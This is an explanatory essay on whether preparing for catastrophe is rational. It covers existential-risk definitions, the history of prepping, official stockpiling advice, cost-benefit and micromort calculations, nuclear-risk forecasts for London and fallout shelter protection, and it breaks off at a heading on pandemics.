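# Is it rational to prepare for the apocalypse? Existential risk, doomsday prepping and wealthy founders' bunkers

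## What prepping, existential risk and rationality mean here

People who fear a global disaster such as nuclear war respond in different ways. A worried family of four stores two weeks of water, which is 56 gallons (about 210 litres) at the rate of one gallon per person per day given in *Build A Kit*, the American government's advice page for households. A technology founder with the same worry pays for a bunker with its own air supply. A researcher who is just as worried spends her career on ways to stop a false alarm from leading to a launch, and may store no supplies herself. The family and the founder are prepping, which means preparing privately, as a household or small group, to survive a disaster. The researcher is working on risk reduction, which means trying to lower the chance that the disaster happens, or the chance that it ends or permanently cripples humanity.

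"Preparing for the apocalypse" can describe what any of these people do, which is one reason arguments about whether it is rational often go wrong.

### Existential risk

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by their scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by their intensity, meaning how badly each of those people would fare. A danger is endurable if its victims can recover or find ways to cope. It is terminal if it kills them or ruins their prospects for good. Bostrom's examples fill a small grid:

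| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A global catastrophe kills or ruins people worldwide but may leave survivors who recover. Bostrom's examples of global disasters that humanity could endure include a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. An ordinary emergency, such as a flood or a week without power, leaves society working outside the affected area, so people there can send help.

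An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, a reference entry on an AI safety research forum, lists permanent global totalitarianism along with extinction. A person could live under such a regime in good health, and no amount of stored food would prevent or end it.

Many writers, though, use "existential risk" to mean extinction alone, according to *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank. A deeper disagreement concerns the word "potential". Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that defining existential risk by lost value ties the field to one group's idea of what is valuable. Bostrom's later work counts a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this puts a billion years of fair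 and sustainable human life without major technical progress in the same class as extinction by nuclear war. They would rather study extinction and catastrophe separately from the ethics of which futures are good. The dispute matters little for most questions about shelters, since people don't build them to guard against technological stagnation. It does matter when someone claims that a shelter protects humanity's future, because that claim depends on a view of which future is worth protecting.

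Much of the writing on existential risk comes from a few overlapping communities. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and part of it gives existential risk a high priority. The rationalist community centers on the forum LessWrong, and its members share an interest in good reasoning and in risk from AI. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Its strong form, as Cremer and Kemp describe it, holds that in some situations people ought to choose whatever they expect to have the best effect on the far future. A person can belong to one of these groups and reject the others' views. For example, an effective altruist may give only to malaria prevention. But Cremer and Kemp place most of the field in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and they note its heavy support from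 millionaires and billionaires, so researchers may well know founders who own bunkers.

### Prepping and survivalism

LessWrong's *Prepping* page defines the practice as "preparing for an emergency or unexpected crisis", which covers much more than doomsday. Members have filed posts under it about a winter freeze in Texas, first aid, car crashes, power cuts and what to do if nuclear war seems imminent.

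Survivalism is the outlook of people who expect social collapse and prize self-reliance. They often add weapons, a remote retreat and self-defence training to the stored food. There is no sharp line between survivalism and prepping, but plenty of people prepare without sharing the outlook. The household that Counter (2024) recommends in *Do Doomsday 'preppers' have a point?* keeps water, familiar tinned food and a wind-up radio under a bed or at the back of a closet, and has no plans to leave the grid. Jim Cobb, who writes survival guides, told Counter that probably 90 percent of the preparation for any one disaster is useful in all of them. That is a practitioner's rough guess, and the disasters in Counter's article are mostly storms, floods and power failures, so it would be a mistake to apply the figure to an engineered pandemic.

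Expensive preparation does not require the outlook either. Yishan Wong, who ran the discussion site Reddit from 2012 to 2014, said technology executives who prepare think collapse is unlikely but would be so bad that it is worth spending a small part of a large fortune to prepare for it. Outsiders who see the purchase usually have to guess at the buyer's outlook.

### From fallout shelters to official checklists

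During the Cold War, preparing at home was close to a civic duty. American civil defence programmes promoted public shelters and family fallout shelters, which keep out radioactive dust, and trained schoolchildren to duck and cover. President John F. Kennedy encouraged Americans to build bomb shelters, according to the news site Quartz. Some people had other reasons to store food. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints long told its members to keep a year's supply, and now advises them to start with enough for three months.

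Survivalism grew up in the late 1960s and the 1970s, when people feared inflation and shortages as much as bombs. In 1967 the libertarian writer Harry Browne began giving seminars on how to survive a monetary collapse, with advice from the architect Don Stephens on building a remote retreat. Howard Ruff's book *Famine and Survival in America* (1974) combined instructions for storing food with a case for owning gold and silver. Kurt Saxon, who started a newsletter called *The Survivor* in 1975, claimed to have coined the word "survivalist". Stephens had popularised a milder word, "retreater", for people who planned to leave the cities and avoid conflict. That word fell out of use, while the more combative image of the survivalist as a householder shooting at looters lasted. By the early 1980s, as the arms race picked up again, survivalists had turned their attention back to nuclear war.

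Interest in prepping rose again after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Hurricane Katrina and the threat of avian flu sustained it. The financial crisis of 2008 drew in people who had never thought of themselves as survivalists. In 2012 the National Geographic Channel launched *Doomsday Preppers*, a reality series whose first episode drew more than four million viewers.

Silicon Valley's interest became public in the same decade. Quartz reported that technology executives and investors were buying gold coins, tinned food, island land and bunkers, and that a home in New Zealand was known as "apocalypse insurance". More recently, the competition to build powerful AI has added a new fear, especially among people who work in the industry, according to *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025). *Bunker Mentality*, an explainer from the Irish broadcaster RTÉ,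 describes a market that now runs from tinned food and back-up generators to custom luxury bunkers costing $10 million to $100 million.

Governments are again advising people to prepare. In March 2025 the European Union urged its 450 million citizens to keep enough food, water and other essentials for at least 72 hours. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the EU cited a growing chance of crisis from war, cyberattacks, climate change and disease. A citizens' panel has since recommended more publicity, including door-to-door visits and household brochures (European Commission, 2026).

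Britain began a three-year campaign called "Be Ready" in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) centres the campaign on three days of disruption. Gulf Times' *Don't panic* (2026) reports that the checklist includes bottled water, food that keeps, a battery or wind-up radio, and cash in case electronic payments fail. Worry about supplies was fresh because a cyberattack on French supermarket chains that month had raised refrigerator temperatures in hundreds of stores, which had to throw away the spoilt food.

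Three days is the most common recommendation for emergency supplies, but some governments advise more. *Map shows countries urging residents to stockpile food as France issues warning* (McFall, 2026) lists three days for France, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Netherlands, about a week for Sweden and Norway, and up to 10 days for Germany. American advice is to have enough for "several days". Counter reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which once suggested 72 hours, now treats that as a minimum and recommends a full week. A household with two weeks of water therefore exceeds the upper end of Germany's recommendation by only four days.

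The British government encourages household preparation partly because it benefits other people. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said that households which can look after themselves take pressure off the emergency services, which can then attend to people in greater need. But the campaign concerns temporary failures of services, so it offers little support for building a bunker.

### Two questions inside "is it rational?"

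The title question asks about a belief and an action. The fear is well founded if the evidence supports roughly the probability that the person gives to the disaster. The question about the action is whether the preparations serve the person's aims, and whether they do so better than other uses of the same money and time.

Whether it is rational to believe a catastrophe is coming depends on the evidence available at the time, not on whether the catastrophe happens. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of its day, because people have to act on their best current estimate. Similarly, some writers expected the Y2K bug, a fault in the way older software stored dates, to cause widespread power cuts and shortages at the start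 of the year 2000, partly because they thought programmers were repairing the code too slowly. The collapse did not come, but that alone does not show that a person who stocked a cellar in 1998 was irrational. That depends on what the evidence in 1998 supported, including the evidence about the repairs. Calling a probability "subjective" does not make every estimate reasonable, because people can honestly believe estimates they reached carelessly.

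Whether a belief is rational and whether acting on it is rational are separate questions. Someone may have good grounds to worry about misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than people and has aims that conflict with human survival or control, and still gain almost nothing by buying a rifle. Conversely, someone who stores water because they wrongly expect the world to end next month will still benefit from it if a water main bursts. A person can also think a disaster very unlikely and still take a cheap precaution, as most owners of smoke alarms do.

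Judging whether it is rational to prepare also requires knowing the aim, which may be to save oneself, one's family or humanity. An event can threaten one of these without threatening the others. Bostrom's example is a limited nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, which might well wipe out the cities under attack but would not be an existential risk, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential.

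Suppose that a man who lives downwind of one of those cities, outside the reach of the blast, builds a fallout shelter under his house. The shelter may be well worth building for his own survival, because radiation from fallout is worst in the first hours and days, and two weeks behind thick walls could save his life. It protects his family equally well only if it has room for them and they can reach it in time, which depends on where they work and go to school. It makes no difference to humanity's survival, because humanity survives that war whether or not he does, and the shelter does nothing to prevent the war. A critic who tells him that he is not saving the world is right, but has not yet given him a reason not to build it.

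## When preparation is worth its cost to one person

The man downwind can settle the matter for himself by comparing the shelter's price with what it is worth to him. The shelter does nothing for him unless the war comes, so its worth depends on how likely the war is, how much the shelter would improve his chance of living through it, and how much he values surviving. Economists combine such quantities into an expected value, the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. One purchase may help in several disasters, so the formula adds them up:

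Net benefit = sum over disasters of (probability × gain in survival chance × value placed on surviving) − cost

The probability has to cover the years the purchase will last. The gain is only the difference the purchase makes. If the man has a 60 percent chance of surviving without the shelter and 70 percent with it, the gain is 10 percentage points.

### The break-even point

People trade money against small risks of death, for instance by paying more for a safer car, even though few could name a price for their own certain death. The unit for such risks is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid one micromort values their life at $10 million when weighing small risks. American regulators use figures of about that size when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

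A purchase breaks even when it cuts the owner's total risk of death by its cost divided by the value placed on surviving. If that value is $10 million, a $300 kit must cut the risk by 30 in a million, or 30 micromorts. A $39,000 shelter must cut it by 0.39 percentage points, or 3,900 micromorts.

Dividing those figures by the chance of the disaster shows how much each purchase must improve the owner's chance of surviving it. If the owner has a 2 percent chance of ever facing a disaster in which the purchase matters, the kit has to raise the chance of survival by 0.15 percentage points to break even, and the shelter has to raise it by 19.5 points. If the chance of the disaster is below 0.39 percent, even a shelter that turned certain death into certain survival would not break even.

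These sums count one life. A kit that serves a family of four needs to save each of them only 7.5 micromorts.

### Blackouts and burst water mains

A kit can be worth buying even if it never saves a life. Suppose a family expects two long blackouts in the next ten years and would pay $150 each time for light, water and a hot meal. Those comforts alone are worth the kit's $300 price, so the kit no longer has to save the family 30 micromorts as well. If $200 of the price goes on tinned food that the family will eat anyway, the kit really costs only $100. Some preparations are also useful in everyday life. Yishan Wong, the former head of Reddit, had eye surgery so that he would not depend on glasses after a collapse, according to The Billfold's *Prepping For The Apocalypse When You Have a Lot of Money* (2017), and he can see without glasses now.

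These smaller benefits matter a good deal, because researchers have found little sign that household kits improve health or recovery. For *Does Preparedness Matter?*, Clay, Goetschius and colleagues (2020) interviewed 1,114 New York households two to three years after Superstorm Sandy. Those with a kit, a plan or a supply of medication did not have better outcomes. Respondents with an evacuation plan had 2.4 times the odds of saying that they had not recovered, probably because people in the most exposed homes were more likely to make one. The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether plans help, but it offers no evidence that they do.

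*Emergency supply kits and medical self-sufficiency* (Rumph, Kieszak and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a survey after Hurricane Ian. The 1,342 responses from southwest Florida showed no clear link between owning a kit and managing without a trip for medicine. The conclusions are limited because the survey did not record what medicine the kits contained. *The Promotion of ‘Grab Bags’ as a Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy* (Pickering, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 31 articles on emergency bags, 22 of which used owning a bag as a measure of being prepared.

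An ordinary emergency kit is unlikely to save many lives. Hurricane Katrina killed people mainly through drowning and injury, which food and blankets don't prevent, according to *Do you want a first-principled preparedness guide to prepare yourself*, a LessWrong proposal for a new handbook. Hunger becomes acute only after a week or two, so a three-day food supply probably saves very few people from starving. Someone who buys an ordinary kit should expect it to make a bad week easier and treat any reduction in the risk of death as a bonus.

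### The middle band

Preparing helps far more in some disasters than in others. In *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Norman (2026) points out that stored food makes no difference if AI kills everyone and isn't needed if life goes on much as before. Preparation is worthwhile only in what Norman calls "messy middle" scenarios, in which things go badly wrong but a person's own precautions still help. Examples might include an AI-enabled pandemic far worse than COVID-19 or a cyberattack on essential services.

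Someone who thinks misaligned superintelligence has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone therefore has no more reason to buy a water tank than someone who puts the chance at 1 percent. They may have slightly less reason, because less probability is left for the disasters in which a tank would help.

Norman advises spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on preparation, then going back to helping prevent the bad outcomes. The money is for a reusable respirator with suitable filters, which costs roughly £20 to £40, and enough food, water and medicine for one or two weeks. Much of the time goes on cybersecurity, including setting unique passwords and agreeing a family rule to check any urgent message asking for money through another channel before sending any. People with plenty of space and money might store enough for a month or two, but Norman thinks the extra benefit is less clear.

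Where the middle band ends depends partly on the budget. A family with thick walls and filtered air may survive a disaster that would be hopeless for one with a cupboard of tins, so the argument alone does not rule out a shelter. The price is a bigger obstacle. To match the kit's value for money, the $39,000 shelter has to save 130 times as many micromorts, mostly in the rarer disasters at the far end of the band.

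Before the COVID-19 pandemic, Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, made a similar case for cheap precautions. Kaufman (2020), in *Disasters*, put the chance of ever needing the extra water in the family basement at about 2 percent, and thought it worth storing because it costs so little. At that probability, containers costing $50 would be a good purchase if the family would pay $2,500 for the water once the taps had run dry, and many families would. Kaufman stresses that the case would be different if the chance were 0.0002 percent. The water would then have to be worth $25 million.

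Michał Zalewski, a computer security researcher who writes as lcamtuf (2015), starts with more ordinary trouble. He defines risk as probability multiplied by consequences, which makes stubbed toes and zombie outbreaks "equally uninteresting". He complains that newcomers to prepping shop for ballistic vests and night-vision goggles when they should get a fire extinguisher and some bottled water and put the rest of their money in a rainy-day fund. He suggests saving about six months' earnings. House fires, injuries and lost jobs are common, and savings help with each. If no disaster comes, the owner still has the savings, but would have lost much of the money spent on a ballistic vest.

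Kaufman worries more about disasters that hit a whole region. When one house burns down, insurers, relatives and neighbours can help because few other people need them at the same time. After an earthquake everyone needs help at once, so supplies at home make more difference. Whose advice to follow depends on the household's savings. A family that would lose its home after two months without wages should probably start with Zalewski's fund. A family with good savings gains little from another $300 in the bank, and cash is not much use if the shops are empty.

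Zalewski thinks the right mindset can matter far more than equipment, but Kaufman (2024), in *Preppers Are Too Negative on Objects*, argues that people who will spend only a little time on preparation should work out what they need, buy it and move on. Buying early also helps other people, because it reduces demand during a shortage.

### Whether to leave London in March 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, some people in London wondered whether to leave in case of a nuclear attack. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group that had won two seasons of a prediction tournament, combined eight forecasters' estimates of the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London over the next month. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy expert at the think tank New America, criticised the forecast and supplied his own figures.

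| Step | Forecasters | Nuclear expert |
|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear fire within the month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| A nuclear weapon then hits London | 18% | 65% |
| An informed resident fails to get out beforehand | 25% | 70% |
| A person still in London dies | 78% | 78% |
| Risk of death from staying for the month | 24 micromorts | 370 micromorts |

Multiplying the forecasters' estimates for the four steps gives 23.5 micromorts, close to the published 24. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about 10 hours of life. At $10 per micromort, avoiding the risk is worth $240. A month away from home would cost most Londoners more than that in lost work and inconvenience, and the group advised against leaving.

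Scoblic's 370 micromorts come to $3,700, or nearly a week of life. Leaving at that level of risk could make sense for someone who can work from a relative's spare room, but not for someone who would lose a month's wages. Scoblic thought a resident might reasonably wait to see whether conventional fighting broke out between NATO and Russia. He put the chance that such fighting would come before any nuclear exchange at 95 percent, so the danger in a month without it was lower than his average.

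Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the middle steps. The forecasters thought leaders would probably find a way to stop before anyone attacked a city like London. Scoblic replied that strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone can control a nuclear war once it begins, and that the forecasters took a confident side in that argument by putting the chance of London being hit at 18 percent.

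The disagreement about escape is partly about when people would leave. Samotsvety's members answered that their readers were unusually alert and would leave early. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Ukraine Post #8*, thought 25 percent was fair for someone who leaves when conventional war starts and 70 percent for someone who waits for the first nuclear weapon. His own estimate for the month was about 100 micromorts.

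A firm plan to leave at a definite signal is therefore one of the best preparations available. If Scoblic's other figures hold, cutting the chance of being trapped from 70 to 25 percent lowers the month's risk from 370 micromorts to about 130. At $10 per micromort, that reduction is worth about $2,400, and making the plan costs almost nothing. But the resident has to follow the plan, and Scoblic wondered how many people would really leave and stay away for months if necessary.

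In October, when the war looked more dangerous, Samotsvety (2022) gave a 5.3 percent chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month. The forecasters guessed that a person who stayed in London for the next one to three months would lose between 2 and 300 hours of life. They still thought most readers would lose more by moving out. This time, though, they recommended leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine, which they expected to raise the risk about tenfold.

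### A 37 percent chance of revolution

The London forecasters broke an unprecedented event into steps and argued over each one, but other people take their probabilities directly from history. In 2018 the stormwater hydrologist B. J. Campbell used the mathematics of flood maps to defend Americans who store food and rifles in case of political collapse. *The Surprisingly Solid Mathematical Case of the Tin Foil Hat Gun Prepper* begins with a house that has a 1 percent chance of flooding each year. The chance that it stays dry through a 30-year mortgage is 0.99 to the 30th power, or 74 percent, so the chance of at least one flood is 26 percent.

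Campbell then counts two violent attempts to overthrow the government, the American Revolution and the Civil War, in the 340 years since 1678, the average founding date of the colonies. That is a rate of 0.588 percent a year, which gives a 37 percent chance of at least one such attempt over an average American lifetime.

The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on a rate drawn from two events. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.07 to 2.1 percent a year, which puts the lifetime chance anywhere between 5 and 81 percent. The interval is also valid only if the underlying risk has stayed the same since 1678. Hydrologists can make a similar assumption about rainfall with some confidence, at least over short periods, but it is much harder to defend for a group of colonies under a distant king, a country divided over slavery, and the United States today. This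 makes Campbell's reference class weak, because the past cases may not be similar enough to the present one. Starting the count in 1866 would give no events. That long peace does not refute Campbell, since a constant risk of 0.588 percent a year would leave a gap of that length about 40 percent of the time.

Campbell concedes that two events make a poor sample and looks abroad for support. He guesses that 3 percent of the world's countries are in violent revolt, and suggests that his annual figure may be too low. But that is the share of countries already in conflict, and he needs the share where a conflict begins each year. If the average conflict lasts ten years, that share is about 0.3 percent. He also counts 465 states that have disappeared since 1453, assumes that half ended violently, and gets one violent end somewhere in the world every 2.43 years. Spread over today's 195 countries,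 that is about 0.2 percent a year for each.

So Campbell's own comparisons suggest a lifetime chance of roughly 15 to 20 percent, about half his headline figure. Even that is an average across fragile and stable states, but it is still high enough that a person could sensibly think about the risk.

If the chance of a revolution is 37 percent, a rifle and ammunition costing $1,000 would break even by raising the owner's chance of surviving one by only 0.027 percentage points. This does not show that the rifle is worth buying, because keeping it at home also adds risk in every peaceful year. Campbell notes that an owner is statistically more likely to use it for suicide than for murder. If the added risk in those years is larger than the protection during a revolution, the rifle does more harm than good, and no probability of revolution that Campbell could defend would make the purchase worthwhile.

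### Objections to the calculation

A sceptic may say that all these probabilities are made up, and some experts on nuclear war come close to agreeing. Scoblic quotes James Acton, who has studied nuclear weapons for more than 15 years, as saying that he cannot estimate even the order of magnitude of the chance that someone will use them. Samotsvety's figures also depended on the method used. Including the highest and lowest forecasts, which had been left out of the March average, would have lowered it from 24 micromorts to 3.1. In October, the forecasters' direct estimate of the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London that month was more than three times as high as the estimate they got by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it.

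How much an error in the estimated probability matters depends on the purchase, because a buyer needs to know only whether the probability is above the break-even point. Stored water is also useful in floods, burst mains and other emergencies with long records of how often they happen, so a tenfold mistake about the probability of nuclear war barely affects whether it is worth buying. The same mistake can determine whether a $39,000 shelter seems worth its price, and the owner may never find out whether it was. Very small probabilities cannot justify very large purchases as long as the buyer places a finite value on surviving. If that value is $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of saving the buyer's life is worth $10.

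A purchase can pass the break-even test and still be a mistake if the same money or time would do more good elsewhere. Time is easy to overlook. If Norman's week means 40 hours of work at $30 an hour, it adds $1,200 to the cost of a $300 kit and raises the break-even point from 30 micromorts to 150. Kaufman's suggestion of a weekend morning takes much less time, but bigger projects can take years. Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, argues that even a real risk of nuclear war should not radically change what people do, unless their actions affect that risk, because normal life is worth living. This is a good reason not to abandon a career for a remote farm that one would otherwise dislike, but it has little force against keeping a box of supplies under the bed.

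Other people say they would not want to live in the world that a catastrophe left behind. Mowshowitz would want to survive a nuclear war with his family, but he accepts that life afterwards would be much worse, and he discounts the value of surviving accordingly. If life after the disaster is worth half as much, the break-even points double, to 60 micromorts for the kit and 0.78 percentage points for the shelter. The discount should be smaller for a storm or a pandemic, because survivors often return to something like their old lives, so the objection counts mainly against equipment that is useful only in the worst disasters. The discount also weakens the case for leaving London, since Samotsvety's 10 hours did not include one.

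Finally, supplies tend to fail together. A flood that cuts off a family's tap water may also fill the basement where they keep their bottled water. If a flood has a 20 percent chance of ruining any one store, two stores in the same basement have a 20 percent chance of being ruined together. Keeping the second somewhere that floods independently reduces the chance of losing both to 4 percent. Storage temperature and expiry dates can also cause problems for stockpiled medication. Pickering and colleagues describe research that found these problems among dialysis patients who left New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina.

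The remedy is to prepare in several ways, many of them cheap. Zalewski recommends keeping a car's tank at least half full and a small box of supplies in the boot. Norman suggests an offline backup of important documents. The LessWrong proposal puts more emphasis on mobility, since many people who escape wars travel long distances, and suggests something as simple as a bicycle with bags. A private shelter instead concentrates expensive supplies in one place that its owner has to reach.

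### What wealth changes

Wong defended wealthy preppers by arguing that they could hedge against collapse with "a fraction of their net worth". In 2025 RTÉ put the fortune of Peter Thiel, an early investor in PayPal, at around $17 billion. A $10 million bunker would take 0.059 percent of a fortune that size. The same share of $200,000, close to the median American family's net worth in 2022, is $118, enough for some water containers, a radio and a few tins of food. A $100 million bunker would correspond to about $1,200. A family with $200,000 that buys a $300 kit spends about the same share of its wealth as a founder with $17 billion who spends $25 million.

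A bunker's price alone doesn't prove that the buyer is panicking. For a person who values survival at $10 million, or $10 per micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death), a $10 million bunker could be worth its price only if it turned certain death into certain survival. But a billionaire gives up very little by spending $10 million, and may reasonably pay far more than $10 to avoid a micromort. At $1,000 per micromort, the bunker breaks even if it cuts the risk of death by one percentage point.

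However, a bunker that does not improve its owner's chance of surviving the disasters he fears is a bad purchase no matter how rich he is, though it might still be worth buying for another use, such as a holiday home.

The founder's wealth also does not reduce what the money could do for other people. The $10 million that he would hardly miss would buy $300 kits for more than 33,000 families. Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, regards prepping as a moral miscalculation, according to the New Yorker article quoted in *Doomsday Prep for the Super Rich* (2017). When acquaintances say they fear an uprising of the poor, he asks how much they have given to their local homeless shelter. A founder who buys a bunker can answer Levchin if he has also given generously, but not if he calls the bunker small change and has given away less than it cost.

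## Which catastrophes a shelter can help with

How much a bunker improves its owner's chance of surviving depends on the disaster. Thick walls and two weeks of food protect very well against fallout but would help little if harvests failed repeatedly.

### Long blackouts and cyberattacks

A long power cut does most of its harm indirectly. Electric pumps stop, so taps run dry, first on the upper floors of tall buildings. Heating fails, food spoils, phones go dead and shops can't take cards. A cyberattack on a power grid or a payments network can cause the same shortages without breaking any machinery. Engineers may restore service within hours or spend weeks making sure the attackers can't shut it down again. Either way, the household needs an ordinary emergency kit, warm bedding and a reserve of any regular medicine.

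How long a power outage lasts depends largely on what has broken. A nuclear explosion near the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that sends surges through wires. FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* warns that the resulting outages could reach tens of miles beyond the blast damage but expects them to last only hours to days. Engineers can easily reset tripped breakers and replace damaged relays. Large transformers take much longer to repair, though FEMA expects the pulse to damage them only within a few miles of the explosion. An outage of several months would probably require transformer damage across a whole region, which some people fear a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere would cause.

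A household reaches the practical limit of what it can store well before then. At one gallon per person per day, a family of four needs 120 gallons of water for a month, which weighs about 450 kilograms. Three months' supply weighs more than a tonne. For most homes, a nearby stream and a good filter, or relatives outside the blackout, are more useful than extra stored water.

Some people can't wait even a few days. *Key Response Planning* (2009), Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's guide to the aftermath of a nuclear explosion, advises responders to plan to evacuate certain people within the first day, including those who depend on dialysis, oxygen or prescription medicine. A long blackout would leave many of them in the same position, and stored supplies can't replace a dialysis clinic.

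A bunker with a generator and a well would let its owner sit out a blackout of several months, but so would an ordinary house with solar panels, batteries and a well. A blackout doesn't make the air outside unsafe, so the house doesn't need to be underground.

### Nuclear fallout

Traditional shelters make the most sense as protection against fallout. When a nuclear weapon explodes at or near the ground, the fireball draws up thousands of tons of soil and debris. Radioactive material condenses on the debris and falls with it over the next minutes and hours, often as grains the size of sand or table salt. A weapon that explodes high enough in the air produces very little local fallout, as happened at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

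Fallout grains do their harm mainly from where they land, by giving off gamma rays that weaken as they pass through walls. Breathing in the dust is a minor concern by comparison, so a shelter needs to put heavy material and distance between people and the grains much more than it needs clean air. Even a building with broken windows can give good protection.

The radiation also fades quickly. By the seven-ten rule, it becomes ten times weaker for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. The Florida Department of Health gives emergency responders the steps: 90 percent of the radioactivity has gone after 7 hours, 99 percent after 49 hours and 99.9 percent after two weeks. Shapiro, Harvey and Peterson (1986), in *Radioactive Fallout*, describe the rule as an approximation for the first six months. A common formula for it is:

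Dose rate after t hours = dose rate after 1 hour × t^−1.2

Suppose fallout reaches a house one hour after an explosion, when the radiation level outside is 100 roentgens an hour. (The roentgen measures exposure to gamma rays, and one roentgen here gives a person a dose of about one rad.) The level drops to about 10 roentgens an hour seven hours after the explosion, and to about 1 after two days. Someone who stayed in the open from the fallout's arrival to the end of the second day would receive about 270 rads in total.

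To find the dose indoors, divide by the building's protection factor, which is the dose rate outside divided by the dose rate inside. Lawrence Livermore's figures for common buildings give these results:

| Location | Protection factor | Dose by the end of day two |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 1 | 270 rads |
| Wood-frame house | 2–3 | 90–135 rads |
| Basement | 10–20 | 14–27 rads |
| Upper floors of an apartment building | 100 | 3 rads |
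| Three feet underground | 5,000 | 0.05 rads |

According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a rapid dose of 200 rads kills about 5 percent of healthy adults who get no medical treatment, and 300 rads kills 30 to 50 percent. At 50 rads or less, the laboratory expects no deaths from radiation sickness and no early vomiting. So the basement reduces a dose that carries a serious risk of death to one that causes no immediate illness. A purpose-built shelter removes most of the remaining dose, which might slightly lower the risk of cancer later but does little more to prevent immediate harm.

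A better shelter matters more where fallout is heavier. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a Cold War study, describes a place where outdoor exposure totals 4,000 roentgens in a week. A family in a basement with a protection factor of 10 would receive almost 400 rems (a rem is close to a rad here) and could easily die. Piling about 18 inches of earth against the windows and exposed walls would cut the dose to 40 rems, and another 18 inches would cut it to 4. Earth costs almost nothing, but a cubic yard weighs about 2,700 pounds, and the family has to finish piling it before the fallout arrives. A ready-made shelter spares them that work, which could save their lives if the attack comes without warning.

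A fallout shelter helps only if its owner is close to it. About 55 percent of the potential exposure to fallout comes in the first hour after the explosion, and about 80 percent within the first day. Draft slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory advise people in poorly protected homes to move to a better building if they can reach one within 15 minutes. A founder at work in San Francisco when a bomb explodes there would be safer in an underground car park than on the road to a bunker two hours away.

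After a single nuclear explosion, FEMA advises staying inside for 12 to 24 hours unless officials say otherwise. After a large attack, people might need to shelter for a few days to more than a month. FEMA's *Nuclear Blasts*, an advice sheet for households, suggests stocking up to two weeks of supplies when the threat rises. Someone with a good basement and an ordinary kit can therefore get through most of these cases. Many American homes have no basement, especially in the South and West, so their owners would gain more from knowing where the nearest large concrete building is.

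An ordinary basement gives little protection close to a nuclear explosion. FEMA expects very few survivors within half a mile of a 10-kiloton explosion at ground level, although some people in deep car parks or subway tunnels might live. Shelter helps much more farther out. Shapiro and colleagues calculated that if a one-megaton, all-fission weapon exploded on the ground, the area in which people would receive at least 450 rads in two days would be about 1,300 square kilometres for those without shelter and 130 for those in basements.

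Remote land also helps, if the buyer chooses it carefully. Shapiro and colleagues describe a simulated attack on about 1,000 American population centres in which 500 rads or more fell on nearly all of the Northeast but on only a few percent of the Great Plains. The simulated attack did not include missile silos. Many of these are in the Great Plains, so a buyer who considered only distance from big cities could end up downwind of some of the first targets in a war.

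### Nuclear winter

A family could survive the fallout unharmed and still starve the following year. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would rise too high for rain to wash it out and would block sunlight for years. Cooler, drier summers and late frosts would ruin harvests, even in countries that had not been bombed. The food shortage would only be starting two weeks after the war, when radiation from fallout has dropped by 99.9 percent.

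The severity of a nuclear winter would depend on how much of each city burned and how high the smoke rose. FEMA thinks that fires after a nuclear explosion in a modern city are poorly understood, but that current American construction makes a firestorm unlikely. If so, less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere than the firestorms of the Second World War might suggest. But FEMA is planning for a single explosion, so its judgement may not hold if hundreds of larger weapons set fire to cities on several continents.

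The food itself is cheap. An adult needs about 2,100 calories a day, which is roughly 600 grams of dry grain and beans, or 220 kilograms a year. A family of four would need about 4.4 tonnes for five years. At $1.50 a kilogram, that comes to $6,600, far less than the $39,000 shelter. The difficulty is keeping the food dry and free of pests for decades before the war, supplying the vitamins and fats that grain and beans lack, and holding on to the food while people nearby are starving.

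Blast doors and air filters don't protect against crop failure, and an owner who had stocked a bunker for one year would run out of food if harvests failed for longer. Farmland in a mild, thinly populated country that exports food, such as New Zealand, would probably be more useful, though its farmers would still need supplies of fuel, spare parts and fertiliser. Most people's chances of survival would depend on what governments and farmers did, for example whether they switched to hardier crops and fed people the grain that now goes to livestock.

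### Pandemics and filtered tents

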